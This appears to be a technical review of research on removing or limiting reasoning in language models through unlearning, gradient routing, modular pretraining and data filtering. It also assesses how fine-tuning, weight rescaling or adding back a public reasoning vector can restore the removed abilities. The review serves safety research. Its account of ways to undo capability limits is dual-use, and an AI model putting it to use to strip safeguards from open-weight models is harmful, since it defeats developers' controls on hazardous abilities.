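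$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

If the model gives "honey" a probability of 0.6 and "milk" 0.02, the loss is $\log 30$, or about 3.4. Training reduces this loss, which is zero when the model gives both answers the same probability.

The training adjusts only low-rank adapters of rank 2 in the attention and feed-forward layers. To protect other abilities, Fu and colleagues also run ordinary text through the model and penalise whatever the adapters add to the activations $h_l$ in each layer $l$:

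$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TextReg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l}\left\| \Delta W_l\, h_l(x) \right\|^2$$

Here $\Delta W_l$ is the adapters' correction to the weights of layer $l$, and the average runs over all texts and layers. The adapters must therefore change the model's answers on the target task while adding almost nothing elsewhere. Two other penalties keep the adapter weights small and concentrate them in a few places.

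In the main experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy fell by 0.20 on analogies and 0.21 on common-sense reasoning. Perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 11.1 in the first case and rose to 11.2 in the second. The average score on the 24 general tasks fell from 0.50 to 0.48 in the first case and 0.47 in the second. The comparison methods located important components and added noise to them. Attribution patching, one of these methods, lowered accuracy by only 0.05 on analogies and 0.13 on common-sense reasoning, and raised perplexity to 12.3 and 15.7, respectively.

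This table shows results for the seven most relevant abilities in the instruction-tuned version of the model. An appendix covers all 24. Before the edits, the general score was 0.497 and perplexity was 11.12.

| Ability removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | General score after | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 93.9% | 51.5% | 0.460 | 11.29 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 94.9% | 56.4% | 0.379 | 12.42 |
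| Temporal reasoning | 65.0% | 37.5% | 0.486 | 11.36 |
| Causal reasoning | 80.0% | 70.0% | 0.489 | 11.49 |
| Analogical reasoning | 79.5% | 75.0% | 0.507 | 11.41 |
| Spatial reasoning | 72.5% | 75.0% | 0.519 | 11.04 |
| Mathematical computation | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.516 | 11.11 |

The logic result is the most encouraging because the edited model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, while its language ability was almost unaffected. Removing common sense did much more harm, lowering the model's general score by nearly a quarter.

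A model that could not tell right answers from wrong ones should score about 50%, so the mathematics score of 0% does not by itself show complete removal. It suggests that the edit trained the model to prefer the wrong answer, and a model that does this every time can still distinguish the two. The loss allows this because it continues to fall after the gap reaches zero. Alternatively, both answers may have become so unlikely that comparing them is uninformative.

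The numbers are uncertain. Each ability had 200 to 400 examples, with a tenth set aside for testing, so a drop of 0.20 is about four to eight questions. The drop for common sense in Llama-3.2 was 0.21 in the main experiment, 0.36 in a comparison of six models and 0.385 in the appendix. Changing the adapter's rank from 2 to 1, 4 or 8 reduced the drop to 0.03. The rank-1 result suggests that the training may be unstable, although Fu and colleagues take the effect of rank as evidence that abilities occupy few dimensions.

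The tasks also involve very little reasoning. "What do you wear on your feet?" tests recall, and "Cat is to kitten as dog is to" needs one step at most. Fu and colleagues measured the target ability only by comparing the probabilities of short answers. They did not test whether an edited model could reach the right answer by another route when working through a long problem in writing, or whether fine-tuning would restore the ability. SCALPEL therefore provides some evidence of selectivity on one-step questions in a very small model, but no evidence that the removal is deep or lasting.

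### Subtracting a reasoning vector

Another approach needs no forget set, because it takes the skill to be the difference between two existing models. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, took two public versions of the same Qwen2.5 model, both trained on GSM8K problems. One had learned by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means imitating worked solutions, and the other had trained with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives a vector with as many numbers as the model has parameters:

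$$v_{\text{reason}} = \theta_{\text{GRPO}} - \theta_{\text{SFT}}$$

Both models are assumed to know the same facts, so subtracting one from the other should cancel the knowledge and leave what reinforcement learning added. The main aim was to add the resulting vector to other models. With the vector and a prompt to think step by step, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 45.1% to 50.0% on GSM8K and from 6.7% to 19.0% on a set of difficult reasoning puzzles.

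They also tried subtracting it:

$$\theta_{\text{limited}} = \theta_{\text{base}} - v_{\text{reason}}$$

In a single run, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 33.4%, so the limited model still solved about three quarters as many problems as before. The comparison may understate the damage, because only the limited model was prompted to think step by step. But the experiment did not test subtracting a random vector of the same size, so some of the loss may come from disturbing the weights in any direction. Adding the vector at 1.5 times its normal strength also gave a lower score than adding it at normal strength.

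Zbeeb and colleagues tested the limited model only on GSM8K. They did not measure its fluency, general knowledge or performance on other kinds of reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether the vector is specific to reasoning.

One sample answer suggests that the limited model still worked through long calculations in steps but made more mistakes. The problem was to follow 960 applicants through several rounds of selection for a fellowship. The model correctly calculated that 600 passed the first round, 360 of those passed the second and 40 passed a retake. It then applied the next rule to the wrong group, left out the 400 people who had already qualified, and arrived at 23 fellowships. The paper gives 294 as the correct answer, although that solution also seems to draw one group from the wrong pool.

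This fits the evidence from steering that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform. If so, subtracting what reinforcement learning added leaves those steps in place. The change is also easy to reverse, because anyone with the two public models can calculate the vector and add it back to recover the original weights.

### When unlearning breaks reasoning by accident

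Researchers who use unlearning to remove facts from reasoning models want to preserve the models' ability to reason. Their failures show how easily unlearning damages that ability, but they don't show that unlearning could remove it while leaving other abilities intact.

Wang and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and cyberattacks from two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. NPO reduced the larger model's accuracy to zero on all three of their reasoning benchmarks. RMU harmed reasoning less, but the chain of thought still contained relevant knowledge in about a fifth of the smaller model's responses, even though the final answers had become much less accurate. Forcing the model to begin with an empty thinking section lowered that share only from 19.7% to 18.9%.

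Their own method, R²MU, adds two terms to the RMU loss:

$$\ell_{\text{RMU}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{unthink}} + \beta\,\ell_{\text{CoT}}$$

The "unthinking" term takes the chains of thought the model produces when prompted to think about pieces of the forget text, and pushes their activations towards a random vector. The last term keeps the model's activations on a set of maths solutions close to those of the original model. The table shows the results with and without this last term.

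| Model and method | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH-500 | GPQA (graduate science) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 33.3% | 86.0% | 38.9% | 53.0% |
| 8B, RMU | 26.0% | 86.4% | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| 8B, R²MU without protection | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| 8B, R²MU | 33.3% | 84.2% | 40.4% | 46.4% |
| 14B, original | 53.3% | 93.8% | 50.0% | 73.4% |
| 14B, RMU | 33.3% | 72.9% | 40.5% | 68.2% |
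| 14B, R²MU without protection | 6.7% | 26.2% | 17.7% | 68.2% |
| 14B, R²MU | 50.0% | 91.0% | 48.0% | 68.4% |

The unprotected version limited reasoning by accident. The smaller model got every reasoning question wrong, yet its MMLU score was about the same as after plain RMU. None of the forget data was about mathematics, but chains of thought about pathogens and malware evidently share enough of the network with chains of thought about algebra that disrupting one disrupted the other.

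The 0% scores probably overstate how selective the effect was. Guessing on GPQA would score about 25%, so a model that scores 0% is not giving usable answers, perhaps because it no longer writes coherent text when it tries to think. MMLU would not reveal this, because a model can answer each question with a single letter. The larger model also still solved a quarter of the MATH-500 problems.

Adding maths solutions to the retain set restored almost all of the lost accuracy, including on GPQA, which is not a maths test. Even a modest amount of reasoning in the retain set could therefore protect the ability across subjects when someone tries to disable it.

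Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, later found that the full R²MU method also breaks reasoning, but on different prompts. They used it to make an 8-billion-parameter model forget invented biographies of authors, then asked the model about those authors and had another AI model judge whether each response was coherent. None of the responses leaked the forgotten information, but the model's reasoning collapsed in 95.0%, 100% and 99.3% of them when it had to forget 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors, respectively. In one example, it wrote a few disconnected words, repeated "to become", and never finished thinking or gave an answer.

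The two studies are compatible because Wang and colleagues measured reasoning on maths and science, while Maccoby and Wang measured it on the forgotten topic. The damage also spread somewhat beyond that topic. A combined score for answers about other authors and general facts fell from 0.787 to between 0.549 and 0.585, though one part of that score penalises repetitive text.

These results are discouraging for a limiter built on RMU. If the forget set consisted of reasoning on every subject, the model might produce the same incoherent text whenever it tried to reason, instead of writing fluently but failing at the reasoning. Maccoby and Wang's alternative avoids this problem because it leaves the weights unchanged. A classifier checks each sentence of the chain of thought, and at the first leak the software cuts the text and inserts a learned vector that leads to a refusal. This method produced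 a coherent refusal to every direct question about the forgotten authors. However, it would not protect an open-weight model, and it depends on recognising the forbidden sentences, which is much easier for facts about an author than for steps of reasoning.

Gradient ascent caused less collapse in the same experiment, but also much less forgetting. After the model was trained to unlearn 10% of the authors, only 19% of its answers were free of leaks, and most of those contained invented details.

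Unlearning can also harm reasoning in models that handle images. In *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) had two 7-billion-parameter models forget profiles of people. For one model, they reported the share of its chains of thought that were valid and supported by the evidence, as judged by a majority of three votes from another AI model. Every method that changed the weights lowered this share, even on people the model was supposed to remember. R²MU did severe damage and often left the model repeating "wait" or "thinking".

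The same paper proposes R-MUSE, which steers activations away from the forgotten information and tries to leave reasoning alone. To find the directions to protect, the researchers compared the model's activations when it answered step by step with those when it answered directly. They then removed those directions from the steering:

$$\Delta h = (I - P)\, v v^{\top} h$$

Here $v$ is the direction for forgetting, and $P$ projects onto the protected directions. With the protection, the model classified 54.0% of the retained profiles correctly, about the same as before unlearning. Without it, accuracy fell to 34.0%. The test without protection also switched off the rule for choosing which questions to steer, so it does not show how much of the loss came from damage to reasoning.

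### Putting a skill in a removable part

All of these methods look for a skill after training has spread it through the network. A developer could instead control which part of the network learns the skill, and later delete that part.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by blocking some of the learning signal. In selected layers, they replace each activation $a$ with

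$$h = m\,a + (1 - m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

The function $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$, but no gradient passes through it. The model therefore makes its predictions with the whole network, whatever the value of the mask $m$. When it learns from a piece of text, the gradient passes only through activations with $m = 1$. To remove a skill, the researchers follow three steps:

1. Expand the model by adding new neurons to some layers.
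2. Train it from scratch, and route the learning from forget text to the new neurons.
3. Delete those neurons, and train briefly on retain text to repair any damage.

Gradient routing made a 28-million-parameter model that wrote children's stories forget stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When only some of those stories were labelled, it worked better than every alternative tested, including leaving the labelled stories out of training. The method was also applied to a model with 700 million parameters.

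Gradient routing can work with incomplete labels because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In another model, they routed learning about the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. After training, that number was also associated with words they had not routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a similar result for an improved method, which removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Unlabeled biology text still mainly changed the parameters set aside for biology.

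The biggest obstacle to unlearning reasoning is that nobody can label every inference in the training text, and absorption could help with this. A developer could route the learning from mathematical proofs, planning problems and long chains of thought to a chosen set of neurons, and hope that those neurons would also absorb the reasoning learned from unlabelled text. But they might also absorb the inferences needed to summarise a contract, which the model would lose when the developer deleted the neurons. If absorption were weak, much of the reasoning would remain in the main network.

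The largest tests so far are of GRAM, the method that adds a removable group of neurons for each sensitive subject. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) applied it to virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, but not to reasoning, in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a module gave nearly the same result as never training on that subject's data, and the removed abilities were harder to restore by fine-tuning than after ordinary unlearning. In larger models, leaving out the data weakened the targeted abilities more and still harmed the others only slightly.

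One design does give logic a module of its own. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, built models with four "expert" modules, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, modelled on networks in the human brain. They started with a pretrained model and made four copies of every layer. A small router sends each token to one copy in each layer. Training had three stages:

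1. The experts trained on 3,055 worked solutions. Another AI model had labelled each sentence by the kind of thinking involved, and each expert learned from the sentences with its label.
2. The router learned to choose among the experts on the same data.
3. The whole model trained on 939,000 general examples, without labels.

The experts kept their specialities through the last stage. In the 1-billion-parameter models, most tokens in maths problems went to the logic expert, though the early layers mainly used the language expert whatever the subject. The specialised models' average scores were slightly higher than those of an ordinary model trained on the same data.

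According to the 2026 version of *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, removing the logic expert from models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters caused large drops on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder maths benchmark. Removing the social expert slightly improved the maths scores. On two broader benchmarks, some groups of questions depended on one expert, while others drew on several. A developer could therefore remove much of such a model's maths ability by deleting a part that is known in advance. However, the models are weak even with all their experts. In the 2025 version, the model built on Llama-3.2-1B solved 34.7% of GSM8K problems and 4.6% of MATH problems, so the experiments provide little evidence about how removing an expert would affect a model capable of long plans.

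Deleting the logic expert is also unlikely to remove all of the model's ability to reason. All four experts started as copies of the same pretrained layers, so the other three began with whatever reasoning the original model had. They also trained on chains of thought and could keep learning to reason in the last stage. GRAM avoids the first problem by separating the modules from the start of pretraining, but only for abilities whose training text the developer can recognise.

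## Fine-tuning experiments that restore removed abilities

Researchers test how durable a limit built into a model's weights is by fine-tuning the model and measuring how much data it needs to regain the lost ability. No published study appears to have done this with a model whose developer deliberately removed its reasoning while preserving its language ability. The evidence comes from studies of models that lost mathematical skill or factual knowledge, and from work on training models to reason with very little data.

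### Unlearning mathematics and relearning it

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They made Qwen2.5-7B unlearn worked solutions to maths problems in successive batches, using gradient ascent, NPO, and a method that trains the model on random tokens in place of the correct ones. They then fine-tuned it on the same solutions. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, after unlearning and after relearning. The original model scored 80.1%.

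| Method | 6 batches, low learning rate | 6 batches, learning rate six times higher | 100 batches, low learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.0%, then 77.8% | 0.0%, then 1.1% | 0.0%, then 0.0% |
| NPO | 71.8%, then 75.7% | 0.2%, then 0.0% | 0.4%, then 0.0% |
| Random tokens | 0.0%, then 77.2% | 0.0%, then 0.0% | 0.0%, then 0.0% |

Only the relearning test could distinguish suppression from removal. The harsher settings appear to have removed the ability durably. But the maths experiment had no retain set, and its results don't show whether the model could still write.

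Results from a second model, Yi-6B, suggest that the harsh settings destroy much more than mathematical ability. Xu and colleagues made this model unlearn research abstracts and program code. After 100 batches of gradient ascent at the high learning rate, its perplexity was too large to calculate, and its score on common-sense questions fell from 73.1% to 19.3%, about the 20% expected from guessing among five answers. Relearning did not repair the perplexity or the score.

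The same model also collapsed at a lower learning rate, and its GSM8K score fell from 39.6% to zero. Fine-tuning it on the abstracts and code restored the score to 39.9%, although this data was not a set of worked maths problems. A model that has lost its reasoning through general damage may therefore regain it from ordinary text.

One setting accidentally produced a model closer to one with a reasoning limiter. Six batches of NPO at the high learning rate lowered Yi-6B's score on GSM8K, a school maths test, to 24.7%, and the relearning stage, again on abstracts and code, lowered it further to 2.0%. The model kept much of its other ability. It still answered 59.4% of the common-sense questions correctly, and its perplexity on retained text was 11.6, compared with 7.8 originally. The experiment did not include training this model on worked maths solutions, which is the obvious way to restore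 the skill.

### How little data restores reasoning

In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) studied a model that lost its reasoning as a side effect of later training. Sheikh fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 579 of its own correct solutions to maths problems, about eight times each. The model then solved 95.4% of 221 held-out competition problems. Twenty updates on everyday instructions, at a high learning rate, cut this to 59.3%, even though Sheikh started the model's chain of thought for it on every problem. The same instructions did not harm a version that had trained on 4,480 different solutions once each.

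A single update on 32 new worked solutions raised the damaged model's accuracy from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five updates, or 160 examples, closed 98% of the gap to the undamaged version. Prompting was much less effective. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the model stopped too early recovered 41% of the lost accuracy.

Sheikh also trained the damaged model on 640 of the base model's responses to ordinary chat prompts. These responses showed how to reason before answering but contained almost no maths, and training on them also closed 98% of the gap. The model had kept its mathematical ability and had mainly lost the habit of reasoning at length.

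A deliberate limiter might be harder to reverse, because a developer could overwrite the model's original weights. Sheikh changed only low-rank adapters, so the original weights stayed intact, along with whatever reasoning ability they held.

Developers also need little data to produce a reasoning model in the first place. Two recipes from 2025, s1 and LIMO, fine-tune a model on at most a thousand worked solutions. Sheikh reports that s1 trains on its examples 5 times and LIMO 15 times. Sheikh also describes a 2026 experiment by Kopiczko and colleagues in which training many times on 400 examples gave better results than training once on 128 times as many.

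These small numbers raise the question of whether such training teaches reasoning or only elicits it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* takes the view that later training elicits abilities the model already has from pretraining. Sheikh's results support this, since the base model solved 94.7% of the competition problems before any reasoning training, as long as Sheikh opened its chain of thought. However, the hybrid experiments by Venhoff and colleagues suggest that imitating chains of thought may also teach some new steps.

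The amount of fine-tuning needed to undo a limiter depends on whether the limiter only suppresses reasoning or removes the intermediate skills that reasoning relies on. A few hundred examples may be enough to restore suppressed reasoning. Removed skills would have to be taught again, and nobody has measured how much fine-tuning that would take. The results with a thousand examples don't apply to that case, because those experiments all started from models that had the skills.

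Engineers already repair damaged reasoning when they compress models. *Gradually Compacting Large Language Models for Reasoning Like a Boiling Frog* (2026) describes pruning a model and then retraining it with worked maths problems and reinforcement learning. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) describes taking models whose weights have been rounded to fewer bits and fine-tuning them on solutions that resume at the model's first mistake. Anyone trying to undo a limiter made by ablation could start from these methods.

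### What happens after knowledge unlearning

Relearning experiments on factual knowledge are more common. By 2024, several groups had restored supposedly forgotten knowledge with brief fine-tuning, sometimes on unrelated data. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Deeb and Roger's 2024 tests recovered more than 88% of the lost knowledge.

Xu and colleagues measured how the amount and type of data affect recovery. They used gradient ascent to reduce Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to zero, then fine-tuned it on different amounts of three kinds of text.

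| Data used, relative to the size of the forget set | Text from the forget set | Text from the retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Fine-tuning on text unrelated to the removed ability also restored it, but took far more text than fine-tuning on related material. This difference may offer little protection when the removed ability is reasoning, because text that calls for inference is common and an attacker does not need the developer's forget set.

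Methods that did not change the weights failed to restore this model's abilities. Five examples from the forget set, reworded questions and a jailbreak prompt all left accuracy at or below 0.03%. Because the model had collapsed and could no longer write, these results are little evidence of how prompting would affect a limited model that still can.

A model can also appear to resist relearning because unlearning damaged it more broadly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a relearning test on versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. RMU models that still worked normally regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and a variant of RMU regained 30. Several models that regained little had also stopped working properly on other text. A developer who reports slow relearning therefore has to show that the model was still useful before the test.

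### Why unlearning is easy to reverse

Xiao and colleagues trace this weakness to where unlearning changes a model's activations. They recorded activations from Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and split them into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much the activations varied along each. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly moved activations along these directions, and relearning moved them back, often reversing more than 90% of the change. Changes along the minor directions were smaller but more durable.

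Their explanation uses a simplified, linear model of training. It predicts that after $T$ steps of relearning, the share of the change that has been undone along direction $k$ is roughly

$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has undone 99% of the change along the first, it has undone less than 5% along the second.

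Xiao and colleagues therefore removed the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training had to act on the minor ones. They combined this with two existing techniques. MLP Breaking trains the feed-forward layers to produce outputs perpendicular to their original ones on the text to be forgotten, and CIR removes dominant directions from the weight updates. The table shows accuracy on the cyberattack questions from WMDP, a four-option multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. In the relearning test, they fine-tuned the model on 80% of the forgotten material and asked it about the other 20%.

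| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and minor directions | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The combination kept accuracy close to random guessing while barely reducing general knowledge. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and restricting the loss to minor directions helped much less without it. When RMU was used with that restriction alone, relearning still raised accuracy to 53.9%.

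The method may work better for removing facts than for removing reasoning. The dominant directions are easy to restore because many different texts share them. The experiments on loss curvature suggest that reasoning also relies on widely shared directions. If it does, a method that avoids those directions would leave much of the reasoning ability intact, and targeting them instead would make the removal easy to reverse.

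### Copying the limited model into a new network

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested a skill closer to reasoning. They trained a small model on English text and all four arithmetic operations, then tried to make it forget multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

Researchers first tested an ideal case. They trained one model without any multiplication or division, then fine-tuned another model, which had already learned both, to imitate its outputs until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they then taught both models to multiply and divide, the imitating model learned much faster, because it had kept something useful from its earlier training that its outputs did not reveal.

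Lee and colleagues then distilled an unlearned model by training a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate its outputs. The new network behaved like the unlearned model but relearned the removed ability much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the forbidden data. The result was weaker when the unlearning had gone badly, as with RMU, which left the arithmetic model with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction.

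Distillation into a new network takes a lot of computation. A less demanding version mixes random noise into the old weights, then trains the resulting model to reproduce the outputs it gave before the noise was added. At its strongest, this version was as durable as retraining on filtered data, used 60% to 80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

Distillation is attractive for a reasoning limiter because the new network is trained only on the limited model's output, so developers would not have to find every inference in the original training data. However, the method needs a limited model that already writes well but reasons badly, and no experiment has produced a convincing one. If that model's summaries still contain inferences, the new network will learn to make inferences too.

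### Could data filtering work for reasoning?

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used medicine as its test case. It compared models trained on filtered data with models trained on all the data and then made to unlearn medicine through RMU. It then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until the model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed the fewest tokens of the four models to recover. A model whose pretraining had hidden the medical tokens needed 13 times as many, one that could read those tokens but did not learn to predict them needed 3 times as many, and one trained without the medical documents needed 1.5 times as many. As the models grew, RMU's resistance to fine-tuning fell faster than that of filtering.

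*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) gives the best indication of whether filtering could work for reasoning, although it did not test reasoning. Marosi and Antal withheld individual skills from models trained on chess games, web text and other data. In the chess experiments, they kept the games intact but stopped the model from learning to predict some or all of the replies to check, the moves a player must make to end an attack on their king.

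For this skill, they found that the odds of a legal reply follow a simple rule. If the model trains on a fraction $f$ of the examples, then, for models that are equally good at predicting the rest of the data,

$$\text{odds}(f) = f \cdot \text{odds}(1) + (1 - f) \cdot \text{odds}(0)$$

Suppose a model trained on all the examples has a 99% chance of giving a legal reply at a given position (odds of 99 to 1), and a model trained on none has a 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1). A filter that removes 90% of the examples gives odds of $0.1 \times 99 + 0.9 \times 1 = 10.8$ to 1, or a 92% chance. A good but incomplete filter therefore leaves most of the skill in place.

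Removing every example of a situation from the training data also left much of the ability to handle it. Marosi and Antal trained other models only on chess games in which no check occurred. When one of these models faced its first check, it ranked the human player's move above all other legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on unfiltered data. The filtered models did not reliably rule out illegal moves, but they had already learned to tell good replies from bad ones.

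The best-trained models that had never learned to predict replies to check needed less than 0.8% of the tokens that a new model would need to learn the skill. The figure rises to between 3.1% and 7.5% if it includes a warm-up phase that contained none of the withheld replies. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty, so they already had most of what the skill requires and were not simply fast learners. In a similar way, a 7-billion-parameter model regained its ability to use the programming language Rust.

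These results are consistent with the medical ones. As models improve, filtering leaves them further behind unfiltered models in the withheld skill, but they also need less fine-tuning to acquire it later. A developer who tests a filtered model only at release would measure the gap in skill but not how much fine-tuning it would take to teach the model that skill.

Reasoning is much harder to filter out of training data than chess or medicine, because so much ordinary text involves inference. Even if a developer removed mathematical proofs, logic puzzles and long chains of thought, the model would still learn to draw inferences from the rest. The more the remaining text supports a skill, the less of that skill the filter removes and the less fine-tuning is needed to restore it. Such a filter could delay the habit of writing long chains of thought, but a few hundred examples may be enough to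 teach it.

### Removing information does not guarantee slow recovery

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, proved that a model whose weights contain no information about an ability is not necessarily slow to learn it. They measure information as mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity does not help to predict another.

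Their counterexample is a tiny model. The input $x$ is either −1 or +1, the correct answer is the same as the input, and the model answers $ax$. The developer releases it with $a = 0$, so it always answers 0 and reveals nothing about the correct answer. Its average error is

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - 1)^2$$

At $a = 0$, the slope of this curve is −1. One training step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1, which makes the model perfect. It recovers immediately because its input already contains everything the task requires and only the last connection was missing. A limited language model could be in a similar position, since the features it uses to follow a story or a contract may also support longer reasoning.

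Rosati and colleagues also tested real models. Deep Ignorance, an earlier work, had reported that a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on filtered data resisted fine-tuning on hazardous biology better than an unfiltered one. Rosati and colleagues rescaled some of the filtered model's weights, which left its outputs unchanged but altered how it responded to training. The table shows accuracy on biology questions after 293 updates, averaged over three runs.

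| Model | Questions used in fine-tuning | Unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered and rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

After rescaling, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one. On unseen questions, rescaling closed only part of the gap between the two models, so filtering may still have had some effect. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. Much of the apparent benefit of filtering therefore depended on how the weights were scaled, which an attacker can easily change.

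Filtering or unlearning may still slow an attacker in practice, but the proof rules out a guarantee based only on what the released model contains. A developer who wants a guarantee also has to limit how the model can change during training.

### Sealing the gradients

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to limit exactly that. They start from a single training step by an attacker. If $S$ measures the forbidden ability, $g$ is the gradient from the attacker's data and $\eta$ is the learning rate, then for small steps

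$$\Delta S \le \eta\, L\, \lVert \Pi g \rVert + O(\eta^2)$$

Here $\Pi$ keeps only the part of the gradient that points in directions relevant to the ability, and $L$ is the most that $S$ can change per unit of movement in the weights. With $\eta = 0.01$, $L = 2$ and a relevant gradient of length 5, one step can raise $S$ by at most about 0.1. If the developer shrinks the relevant gradient to length 1, the limit falls to 0.02. Ordinary unlearning lowers $S$ but may not shrink this gradient.

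The defence uses a property of the neurons in the feed-forward layers of Llama and Qwen models. Each neuron's input $u$ passes through a curve called SiLU, which is nearly flat when $u$ is very negative. Its slope is 0.5 at $u = 0$ but only about 0.01 in size at $u = -6$. Very little of the gradient gets through at that point, so the neuron's weights barely change. The method has three stages:

1. Fine-tune a disposable copy of the model on examples of the forbidden ability.
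2. Find the neurons whose inputs rose most during this training.
3. Return to the original model and train it to keep those inputs strongly negative on forbidden text, while suppressing forbidden answers and preserving normal ones.

Li and colleagues tested the method on facts about invented authors that the models had never learned. An attacker then fine-tuned each model on those facts. The table shows the highest score for reproducing the facts achieved by any version that kept at least 90% of its general usefulness.

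| Model | No defence | Sealed with other facts about the same authors | Sealed with the attacker's own facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.1% | 27.9% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.8% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.7% | 86.2% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.8% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 66.1% | 59.4% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.5% | 98.4% | 96.1% |

The middle column matters most for reasoning, because developers cannot predict which worked problems an attacker will use. In that column, the defence helped some small models but barely protected Qwen3.5-9B, and the largest Llama model scored higher with the defence than without it.

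The results on hazardous knowledge were better. After 125 updates, a sealed 7-billion-parameter model answered 34.1% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for the undefended model. But a model protected by RMU alone scored 34.8%, so most of the protection came from RMU. RMU did much worse in Xiao and colleagues' relearning test, which used a different model. This suggests that the 125-update attack was fairly mild.

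The limited success is not surprising, because the mathematical bound covers one small training step, while real fine-tuning takes hundreds, and sealed neurons can partly reopen during training. In one Qwen model, sealing reduced the average slope at the selected neurons by only about 23% on the attacker's text. It also reduced the slope by 11% on ordinary text, although three small models could still learn from economics texts afterwards. The overlap between sealed neurons and those needed for ordinary training would probably be larger for reasoning, since customers would need many of the same neurons for their own training.

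### Open weights and hosted fine-tuning

An attacker with open weights chooses the data, the learning rate and the number of attempts. The attacker can also rescale the weights before fine-tuning, and can share a low-rank adapter once it works. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed unlearning research through mid-2026 and found no method that truly forgets, meaning that the resulting model matches one retrained without the forbidden data. They point out that most published evaluations assume an attacker who can only send prompts, which understates the threat to open models.

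Restoring reasoning looks even easier than restoring hazardous knowledge. Restoring a model's knowledge of pathogens requires text about pathogens for training, which may be hard to find or assess, whereas worked maths solutions are public and another model can generate more. Developers should expect some users of an open-weight model to restore its reasoning with hundreds or thousands of examples, unless the limiter removes far more than the methods tested so far do.

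Outsiders can fine-tune a hosted model to restore removed abilities only if the developer offers fine-tuning or someone steals the weights. A developer that sells fine-tuning still sees the customer's data, controls the learning rate and the number of updates, and can test each customized model before the customer uses it. None of the relearning experiments used a commercial fine-tuning service, so how well these controls work is unknown.

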